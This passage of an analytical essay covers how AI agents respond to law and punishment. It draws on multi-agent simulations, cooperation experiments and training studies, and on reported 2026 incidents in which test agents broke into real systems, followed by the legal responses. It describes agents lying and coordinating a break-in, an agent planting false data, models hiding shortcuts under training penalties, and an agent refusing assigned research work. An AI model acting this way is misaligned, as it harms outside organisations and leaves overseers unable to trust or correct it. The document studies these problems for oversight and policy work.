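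O'Keefe and colleagues reply that people disagree about which values are good, and that AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics on users. The law of a democracy has a better claim to bind everyone because it is public, elected representatives can change it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues see obedience to law as an additional constraint and do not want it to replace moral reasoning.

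This is a good answer to the question of whose values an AI should have, but it does not make those values easier to instil. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints. A developer who tries to build a kind AI and fails might also fail to build a lawful one. Their proposal therefore offers more protection against people who misuse obedient AIs than against misaligned AIs. It also still depends on the AI's values, since the AI must at least value obeying the law.

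Developers already combine the two approaches. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the model's behaviour, does not include obeying the law among its absolute limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that all AI constitutions could in principle be required to begin with a common section that takes precedence over the rest. *Superintelligence and Law* suggests that the law could be that section.

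The tests give some reason to think that agents' refusals already depend largely on their values. GPT-5.2 never deleted the evidence of a violent crime, but it nearly always scraped websites that prohibited scraping when the request simply told it to. Many people would draw a similar line, because helping to hide an attack on a colleague is far worse than copying a web page. An agent that refused purely because an act was illegal would have treated the two cases more alike.

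## Simulated towns and markets that punish AI agents

A test with one agent can show whether it refuses an illegal order. Deterrence also depends on what other agents do, so testing it requires many agents interacting. Since 2024, several research groups have built small societies of language-model agents.

### A town without enforcement

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town called Emergence World, where ten AI agents talk, work, hold votes and write laws. They can also punch one another, set fire to buildings and steal, although the town's constitution forbids it. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The town has a police station where agents can report crimes, but in the first experiments reports had no effect.

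Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran the town for 15 days with each of four language models. They describe one run for each model and say that repeated runs had similar results. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, and all of them survived. Ten running on Grok 4.1 Fast turned to violence and arson, and all died within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived but kept committing crimes until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they never voted on anything and all died too.

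No agent in these towns faced the threat of punishment, so deterrence can't explain why the Claude agents were peaceful. But they were not always honest. The town's accounts confirm 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which a Claude agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none while it still had some.

In a fifth town, the researchers mixed agents running on all four models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. If so, living among these neighbours reduced crime, as punishment is meant to do. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the characters they played may also have affected how often they committed crimes.

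### Blocking crimes and punishing them

David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin of the company CoordX rebuilt the town and added enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026) reports on 79 runs. All ten agents used a Grok model, because Grok had produced the most violent town. The agents could commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and each agent took one turn per simulated hour.

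The researchers mainly wanted to compare prevention with deterrence. In the prevention setup, software checked every action and blocked the four crimes. In the deterrence setup, the software allowed the crimes, but a victim or witness could report them. If the report succeeded, the offender lost "influence", a kind of status that determined its pay.

In one version of deterrence, proof depended on witnesses, and the software accepted correct reports with a fixed probability for each crime, based on Australian police statistics, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other version, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, so correct reports always succeeded. The agents' instructions correctly stated which version applied.

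The first of four studies showed that keeping a record does little by itself. When the software signed every action but nobody used the signatures, the agents behaved much as they had without signatures. The researchers also tried allowing a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching, much as thieves in Bogotá seem to have moved to other streets.

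The second study made crime more profitable by rewarding attackers with influence and thieves with credits. The totals below cover five runs of each version. Anchor is one of the ten agents.

| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, with proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
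| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals vary too much between runs to support the apparent finding that punishment made crime worse. With proof from the record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. Agents also had to walk to the police station to report a crime. They reported only 16% of crimes in the version with witnesses and 4% in the version with the record, so offenders faced little risk of punishment in either.

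The last row shows zero because the software was built to block crimes, and it blocked all 37 attempts. Prevention can work this well when somebody has listed the harmful actions in advance and the barrier holds. The agents here had no way to attack the software. But it did not check what they said to one another, so it would not have stopped the Claude agents from lying about their credits.

For the third study, the researchers let agents report crimes from anywhere, and agents then reported about a third of them. Reports succeeded 92% of the time with the record and 42% of the time with witnesses, mostly because of the probabilities the researchers had chosen. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses, and there were fewer with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. This is modest evidence that more certain punishment reduces crime among AI agents, as it does among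 people.

### The agent that kept offending

Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed its next crime on its next turn, within one simulated hour. Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict and not as a drawback, so punishment seems to have served the goal in its profile.

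The sanction may also have been too small. According to a rough calculation in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a successful intimidation brought 80 units of influence and a proven report cost 210. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so even with certain proof the expected penalty was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69,

which is less than the gain. By Becker's rule, a calculating agent would have carried on. Crime would have stopped paying if agents had reported just over 38% of offences, so the experiment came close to a proper test of deterrence without quite being one.

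However, Anchor does not seem to have been weighing costs and benefits. In some runs of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of influence, which removed much of the reward for crime. Crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. An agent that ignores the reward for crime will probably ignore a fine too.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. In the third study, they committed 28 crimes in total when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. In the second study, their total fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 and 9 with it. Becker's rule doesn't explain this either, since crime was still profitable on average. The instructions for the version with the record included the claim that a reported crime "is always proven", and that wording may have had more effect than the sanctions.

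In the second study, offenders later committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them in the version with witnesses, and 33 in the version with the record, with 25 of those 33 in a single run. The researchers call this retribution. Some of it may have been coincidence, because an agent that chose its victims at random from the nine others would direct about 11% of its crimes at any one of them, and these figures are about 10% and 13% of all crimes. Either way, a successful report did not protect the agent that made it. People in Greenland faced a similar risk, and fear of being the next victim kept them from standing up to the shaman.

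The evidence against deterrence is therefore narrow. It comes mostly from one character, Anchor, running on one model for two or three days. The sanction left Anchor free to attack again an hour later, whereas a human court would have jailed it long before its fifty-fourth conviction. In the mixed town of Emergence World, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three crimes, so the model matters as well as the character's profile. The researchers were testing their own company's product, although they published their hypotheses before each study and released all their data.

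Anchor is still a useful warning. Its operator gave it a goal that made punishment pointless, and the other agents could not change that goal. Anyone who deploys an agent in the real world could do the same, deliberately or by accident.

### Threats that worked

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger response to the threat of punishment. Language models played 10,000 people whose age, income, education and other traits matched national statistics. Each person made one choice in each of several situations, such as whether to steal from a luxury shop or whether to attack someone with a bottle in a bar. The researchers varied what the person believed about punishment from 0 (people rarely get into trouble) to 5 (the penalty is extremely severe).

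Crime was highest at level 0 and fell as the threat grew. In the main test, no agent chose a crime from level 3 upwards, where serious consequences were likely. Punishment became both more likely and more severe as the level rose, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of certainty and severity. The results do fit Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test, in which Gemini followed the rule again once the fine was large and an audit was likely.

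The experiment provides less clear evidence about AI agents acting for themselves. The models were predicting what a particular kind of person would do, and their training data includes a great deal about people avoiding prison. Anchor was also playing a character, one that enjoyed trouble. In both cases, the agent's response to punishment came largely from its assigned role. A developer might be able to use this by giving agents roles in which they take penalties seriously, but the role would then supply some of the restraint that a conscience supplies in people.

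Wang and colleagues also simulated a town with three workers, a company that aimed to increase its profits, and an AI legislature that could write new laws. When the legislature banned one way of exploiting the workers, the company looked for another that was still legal. The company took the penalties into account, as offenders do in Becker's model, but the workers still needed the legislature to keep finding and closing loopholes.

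### When the enforcer cheats

In the experiments so far, the software that judged reports was honest. The fourth study in *Guardrails Between Agents* dropped this assumption and divided the ten agents among three organisations. Software again blocked the four crimes, and agents could report any that got through.

In one version, Anchor's organisation hosted the town, so it ran the software and kept the only record. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against members of the other organisations. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 against agents of its own organisation. The host rejected all 42 complaints from agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, punishing an innocent agent each time.

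In another version, each organisation kept a copy of the record and checked what the others' agents did. An action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. The same cheating then led to no crimes or false convictions in five runs, because one honest organisation could stop a crime. The rule would also let one dishonest organisation block lawful actions, but the researchers did not test this.

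Agents of the two honest organisations did little to protect themselves from the cheating host. They made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed expelling a member of the host's organisation, although the rules allowed it. A forager band would have realised sooner that complaining was useless, and might have moved away.

The workers in *Law in Silico* adapted more. When the researchers made the legal system corrupt by having it overturn 70% of the decisions in the workers' favour, the workers went from filing seven lawsuits per run to about four. The company, which had filed one per run, now filed about four and used the courts to suppress the workers, who turned to protest and sabotage. The two experiments used different models and gave the agents different roles, so it is hard to say which reaction is more typical.

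### Do agents punish the right behaviour?

Without police, deterrence depends on agents who will give up some of their own resources to punish others, and who choose the right targets. Many students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish those who contributed little to a common pot, which kept contributions high. Language models do this much less reliably.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a similar game with models of several sizes. The option to punish raises what people give in the last round by about 12 units, but it did not raise what the models gave. Agents that gave more were punished more. Some people in Athens and Muscat also punished generous players, possibly out of revenge. Agents that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, so revenge does not explain the models' behaviour. Where the tendency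 to punish generous agents was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose in each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. Most of the older models joined the first group and gave generously. Llama 3.3, for example, gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people had given in an earlier experiment. But people in that experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite. DeepSeek-V3 handed out about 20 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o never punished anyone.

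Several models that reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time. Its written reasoning was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Not every reasoning model behaved this way, and the experiment dates from early 2025. But o1-mini's results show that agents that calculate well and pursue only their own payoff may avoid the institution that would punish them, leaving nobody to enforce its rules.

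The option to punish sometimes helps even when agents hardly use it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents decided how much to give to strangers, who received double the amount. After each game, the richest half survived, and newcomers learned from the survivors' strategies. In some runs, agents could also spend money to destroy twice as much of another agent's money.

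Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer when they could punish each other, although they did so in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer, while the option made little difference to GPT-4o agents. A threat is best when agents rarely have to carry it out, because they then spend almost nothing on punishment. However, the Claude groups' results varied a lot across the five runs, so some of their gain may have been luck.

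### Contracts, courts and mediators

Agents may not need to be as willing to punish if the penalty is automatic. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in games where each player gains by letting the others down. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player 1 more, whatever the other does, and the models always defected when the game had no further rules.

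A contract can change this. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector will pay the other 2. The defector then keeps 1 and the victim ends up with 2, so cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Contracts like this were among the most effective remedies that Tewolde and colleagues tried, along with mediators, neutral parties that the players could allow to act for them. Playing repeatedly also helped, but much less when partners kept changing.

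The contract results are better evidence for deterrence than the simulated towns. The penalty in a contract is certain, the victim receives the money, and nobody has to report the offence to the police. The agents were also trying to score well. Contracts can rarely handle real offences this well, because the parties have to foresee the offence, agree on a penalty and trust somebody to collect it.

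*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several remedies in a more complicated setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own gains. Over 200 rounds, they also added 16 agents programmed to cheat regardless of the penalty.

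Honest traders gained the most when the market had a mediator, which prevented cheating if both traders used it. They gained 1,556 units on average over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when traders could only talk to one another. The average was 852 with a court that charged a small fee for complaints and fined the guilty, and 685 when any trader could pay to punish another.

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. They think punishment did worse because traders left it to others and the court's fees put off victims. This can't be the full explanation. In the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheats arrived, traders gained 318 units with no remedy, 206 with the court and 189 with private punishment. If traders who could punish others had declined to do so, they should have done about as well as those who never had the option. Perhaps they wasted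 resources punishing one another, or perhaps chance played a large part, since the researchers ran each version only once.

Two other results complicate the conclusion. Honest traders gained 1,288 units when a regulator automatically warned, fined and suspended offenders, slightly more than they gained with no remedy, so punishment may work better when victims do not have to pay for it. With contracts, which had worked well in simple games, honest traders gained only 1,130 units. Traders had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as without contracts.

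The mediator's success depends on its honesty. It was part of the researchers' software, so no trader could bribe or control it. A dishonest mediator could do what the cheating host did in the simulated town. Even an honest mediator could not stop agents from harming the market through what they said. When the researchers replaced the programmed cheats with language models told to sabotage trade, the most effective saboteurs spread rumours that nobody could check and made offers they did not intend to honour. Honest traders' gains fell by 13%, though the market survived.

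### Penalties in training

A fine in a simulated town changes an agent's situation and the text it reads, but not the model behind the agent. Training does change the model. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. A low score is the nearest thing to punishing a real model. It can work even if the model has no fear or foresight, so it is more like forming a habit than making a threat.

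Training can also teach a model rules without penalising it for breaking them. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions a method that trained one model further on documents about how it should behave. This reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 54% to 7%, a far larger change than Anchor's 54 sanctions produced.

Penalties in training, like policing, only reach misconduct that somebody notices. Suppose a model can do a task properly, take a shortcut openly, or take one without mentioning it. If the scoring penalises only open shortcuts, both other options score better by comparison, so the model may learn to do the task properly or may just learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

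*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would look like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

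That policy protects a valuable source of evidence, since the models' reasoning in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test nearly always mentioned the regulation they were breaking. If developers used this reasoning to identify and penalise offences during training, models might mention their violations less often and so make later offences harder to detect.

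## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the legal response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems while developers were testing the agents. Police and prosecutors had to decide what to do about attacks that no human had ordered or planned. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) gathered the public reports on these and similar incidents and compared them with theories of human crime.

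### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents carried out the largest attack. In May, an agent in training left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file, and agents began using the store as a message board. OpenAI staff noticed problems late that month but did not respond adequately. In early July the company rebuilt the store after an outage, which erased the board. Four days after the outage, agents working on cybersecurity tasks recreated it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

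The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later.

Investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that they mostly joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scoring. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the right answer but wrongly wrote in their reasoning that they would also be scored on their method. None of these explanations involves a wish to harm Hugging Face.

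Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude agent, working alone for 10 to 34 hours, got into real systems. According to its instructions, the agent had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. It repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but treated its ability to reach the company's systems as permission to enter them. A third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

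Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, which Meta blamed on a "misconfiguration". Google made a similar disclosure. In tests where the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access, one agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer refused.

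### Looking for a human who meant it

American prosecutors would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old law that makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. The word "knowingly" makes a prosecution difficult. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that there was no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. He expects that even if an agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. The incidents come close to what Abbott and Sarch call hard AI crime, where no identifiable human has a guilty mind.

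In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models to commit crimes. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, but had no plans to regulate the technology. A White House executive order directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to get into computers illegally. These statements may deter criminals who use agents to break into computers, but they give companies much less reason to test their agents carefully. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation of the break-ins.

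A conviction may not require intent, because recklessness is enough for some crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible even though he never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone. Such a case would depend on what the company knew beforehand, so the warnings OpenAI staff saw in late May could matter a great deal.

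Lawyers and politicians have also discussed consumer-protection rules and new federal laws. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concluded that existing law might not give a clear answer. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the bill's supporters argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, which is close to Becker's reasoning.

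Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

A bill in the House of Representatives would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This is incapacitation, and it could work even on a model that the threat of punishment doesn't deter, as long as the company can carry out the order.

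### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in civil court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while leaving out safeguards that it builds into its public models.

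Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. His case therefore depends on what OpenAI knew and what it told people. He does not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted a break-in, whereas the need to prove this is the main obstacle to a criminal case.

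*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his first point, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

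Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count every misled customer and reach a far larger sum. Court-ordered changes and the loss of profits are probably more serious threats to OpenAI than the penalties.

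OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. That is about a third, close to the share of property crimes that American victims report to the police. But burglary victims usually gain nothing by keeping quiet, whereas a company that is penalized for every incident it admits has a reason to look for fewer of them. Bonta's approach partly avoids this problem by also treating misleading statements as violations. It would work better if companies expected much larger penalties for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

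### Theories of opportunity

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. They compared these incidents with 11 families of theories about human crime, checking whether each theory's main elements appear in the record. They separated the evidence that an agent acted from the evidence about why it acted. This was sensible because Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents without having to change its view of which models were involved. It first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation, and later concluded that this reasoning was biased.

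Routine activity theory fits the record well. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around, as when a thief finds an unlocked bicycle outside an empty station. Later versions added "handlers", who watch potential offenders, as parents do with teenagers, and "place managers", who control the setting, as a bar owner does.

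The theory applies easily to AI because it assumes a supply of likely offenders, whether they are greedy, angry or computer programs. OpenAI had no handler, since no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. The company says the monitor it uses now would have warned its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. The setting was also insecure, because the software store gave the agents a way onto the internet. Hugging Face had a guardian, but its security software failed to alert the staff on call.

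Guarding one place can also move offences elsewhere, as seems to have happened in Bogotá. When a web security service blocked an AI agent from downloading a public dataset from an Australian health agency, the agent downloaded the same file from one of the agency's less protected servers.

Robert Merton's 1938 strain theory fits less well. It holds that people find illegitimate ways to reach a goal when their society stresses the goal more than the legitimate means. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and 93% of the discussion on the message board was about those 198, though they may still have been possible. In the British tests, faulty instructions left some agents without a permitted solution, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions. The theory still suggests a useful remedy, which is to give agents an honest way to give up on a task they cannot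 do. OpenAI now rewards its agents for stopping safely.

Opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because agents with similar opportunities behaved differently. About 500 of the agents that used the board did not join the attack. Some may never have had the chance, but others refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". When Anthropic repeated its tests, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A theory that takes likely offenders for granted cannot explain this difference, which probably comes from how Anthropic trained the models. Both better guards and more scrupulous agents would have helped.

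### What happened to deterrence

Classical deterrence requires an offender who expects a sanction, and Lemieux and Abouzeid find no evidence in the record that the agents expected one. The agents compared options and changed tactics, as offenders do in Becker's model, but the developers, their partners and the victims bore the consequences of the break-ins.

Nobody seems to have threatened the agents involved, so the break-ins don't show that threats fail to deter AI agents. It is unclear from the record whether these agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face if they had expected to lose something by going in.

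Some evidence suggests that agents are less candid when they are watched. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Human offenders also adapt to surveillance. The criminologist Bruce Jacobs found that the risk of arrest changed how crack dealers sold drugs more than whether they sold them, a pattern known as restrictive deterrence.

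Penalties in training can have a similar effect, as happened when Google accidentally penalised Gemini's written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues had already found in a 2025 experiment that models penalised for "bad thoughts" hid their intentions and kept misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid see this as a warning for Nerantzi and Sartor's plan to deter AI agents with sanctions. Developers who punish agents through training would have to keep the evidence they use for monitoring separate from the behaviour they penalise.

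The theory that crime comes from poor self-control fits the record especially badly. It describes offenders as impulsive and short-sighted, but Anthropic's agents kept going for 10 hours or more. Measures that deter impulsive offenders by making crime inconvenient, such as a stiff lock on a door, may therefore be less effective against agents.

### Deviant, unlawful or criminal

Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents "deviant" because "criminal" would imply intent and blame. They define deviance as departing from a rule that somebody holds, such as a user, a developer or the owner of a website. A researcher can establish that an agent departed from a rule without deciding whether it has a mind. Lemieux and Abouzeid also avoid relying on "misaligned" because it is the developers' own word and draws attention away from the platforms and other organisations that might have stopped the agents.

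Some deviance by AI agents may be worth keeping. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent declined to invent new ways for AI systems to misbehave, and later agents that read its notes in a shared notebook also declined. Researchers noticed only after three days. In another group's test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, planted false data that made it look successful, and hid this in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which could not report a safety concern itself, gave an employee the evidence to do so.

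Lemieux and Abouzeid would review such acts by asking whether the agent stayed within its authority, whether it left a record, and whether a human could see what it was doing and overrule it. Opus 4.5 does much better on this test than Gemini. However, attacking a hospital is wrong even if the agent does it in full view of its operator, and Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that openness alone doesn't make an act acceptable.

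Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls an agent's behaviour deviant if it departs from technical or social expectations, unlawful if it breaks a civil law, contract or regulation, and criminal if it falls under criminal law. His examples of criminal behaviour include unauthorised entry into computer systems, so the attack on Hugging Face looks criminal by his definition. Lemieux and Abouzeid would not call it criminal, because the agents lacked a guilty mind. The disagreement has little effect on what a victim should do, but it matters to a prosecutor, who needs someone to charge.

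### Offences that no single agent planned

Campedelli is mainly concerned with how AI agents interact. They can learn from each other and coordinate, which may produce harmful behaviour that nobody programmed and that is hard to detect. For example, two agents might collude to distort prices in an online market. Economists have found that pricing agents can settle on prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Laws against price-fixing usually require proof of an agreement, so they might not apply even if customers were paying cartel prices.

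The attack on Hugging Face also grew out of interaction between agents. It can be traced to a message board that began with a request for a missing file, and OpenAI attributes the attack's scale to agents pooling their work. One agent hesitated to join until another posted "GO authorization arrived!", which is much like how human gangs recruit.

Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the agents may have acted alike without influencing one another much, because they were instances of the same or similar models. Keeping agents apart would prevent many offences if they had talked one another into the attack, but if they all reacted to the same situation in the same way, 700 isolated agents might make 700 separate attempts. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know which agent had read which messages, and when.

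Campedelli doubts that criminologists can assume machines will copy humans, and asks whether theories developed for people will be enough to explain machine crime. The evidence from 2026 suggests that some will be. Theories about places and opportunities applied well to machines, while those that depend on emotion or social ties mostly did not.

### Who should have stopped them

Lemieux and Abouzeid assign responsibility for prevention to whoever controls the agent, the setting or the target.

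| What needs controlling | Who controls it | What failed in 2026 | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its developer, or its operator after release | OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning or act adequately on early warnings | Monitor tests, pause suspicious activity and reward agents for stopping safely |
| The setting | Developers, testing partners and software platforms | Anthropic's partner left the internet connection open | Check that tests are isolated and tell agents which systems are off limits |
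| The target | The organisation that owns it | Hugging Face's software did not alert staff to the intrusion | Make sure that serious warnings reach someone who can act |

Developers have the main responsibility in most of the cases, because they usually control the agents. OpenAI now requires its staff to pause any suspicious activity they cannot explain within 30 minutes. Lemieux and Abouzeid keep these duties separate from blame and legal liability. Hugging Face was in a position to limit the damage, but that does not make the attack its fault, just as a burglary is not the fault of someone who forgot to set the alarm.

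Agents have no duties in this scheme, because they don't control the conditions that led to their behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. In practice the two proposals overlap, since a developer would have to build an agent that follows the law. But some agents refused to attack Hugging Face when the monitoring, the isolation and the alarm had all failed. Leaving agents out of the list of controllers makes it easy to overlook their refusal as a final safeguard.

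### The incidents nobody reported

The 18 incidents are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. They cannot show how often agents break rules, because Lemieux and Abouzeid have no comparable cases in which agents behaved well, and most of the reports do not give the number of tests run. The exception is the British institute's report, in which agents did something unapproved in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, but the institute had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public.

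Companies may not know about all their own incidents. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four incidents. OpenAI has said reviewing its logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations its agents may have affected.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and its provision on deceptive models excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied would fall outside the law, though they leave the final answer to lawyers.

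Outside investigators can find things that companies miss or do not disclose. The research organisation Transluce examined the public records of a website that scans links for security threats, and found signs of agents probing other organisations' systems as early as March, two months before the earliest activity previously known. Transluce did not need OpenAI's permission or logs, because the agents had left traces on a site that OpenAI did not control.

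## Stopping an AI that punishment cannot reach

When threats fail, societies sometimes use physical means to stop people from offending. Forager bands sometimes killed men whom mockery and exile had failed to restrain, and modern states lock up people who keep offending. In August 2006 Italy released about a third of its prisoners under a collective pardon. *Incarceration and Incapacitation* (2013), by the economists Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael, found that crime rose soon afterwards, by more than a dozen reported offences a year for each person released. The threat of prison had already failed to deter these people, but imprisonment had still kept them away from the public.

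Prison works because a person has only one body, so once guards have locked it up, they don't need to search for another. But a prisoner can still give orders. In May 2006, the jailed leaders of the First Command of the Capital, a São Paulo gang, used mobile phones to direct attacks that killed dozens of police officers and guards.

An AI agent consists of a model (a very large file of numbers called weights), the computers that run it, and the accounts through which it acts, so there is no body to lock up. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. The authorities can act against any of these parts, but each measure leaves some part of the agent in place.

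| Measure | Who can take it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the job | Whoever runs the model | Programs that the agent has already installed elsewhere |
| Withdraw computing power | The owner of the data centre | Copies running on other machines |
| Revoke accounts | The services that the agent uses | Stolen accounts, or new ones under false names |
| Delete copies | Whoever holds the files | Copies that nobody has found |

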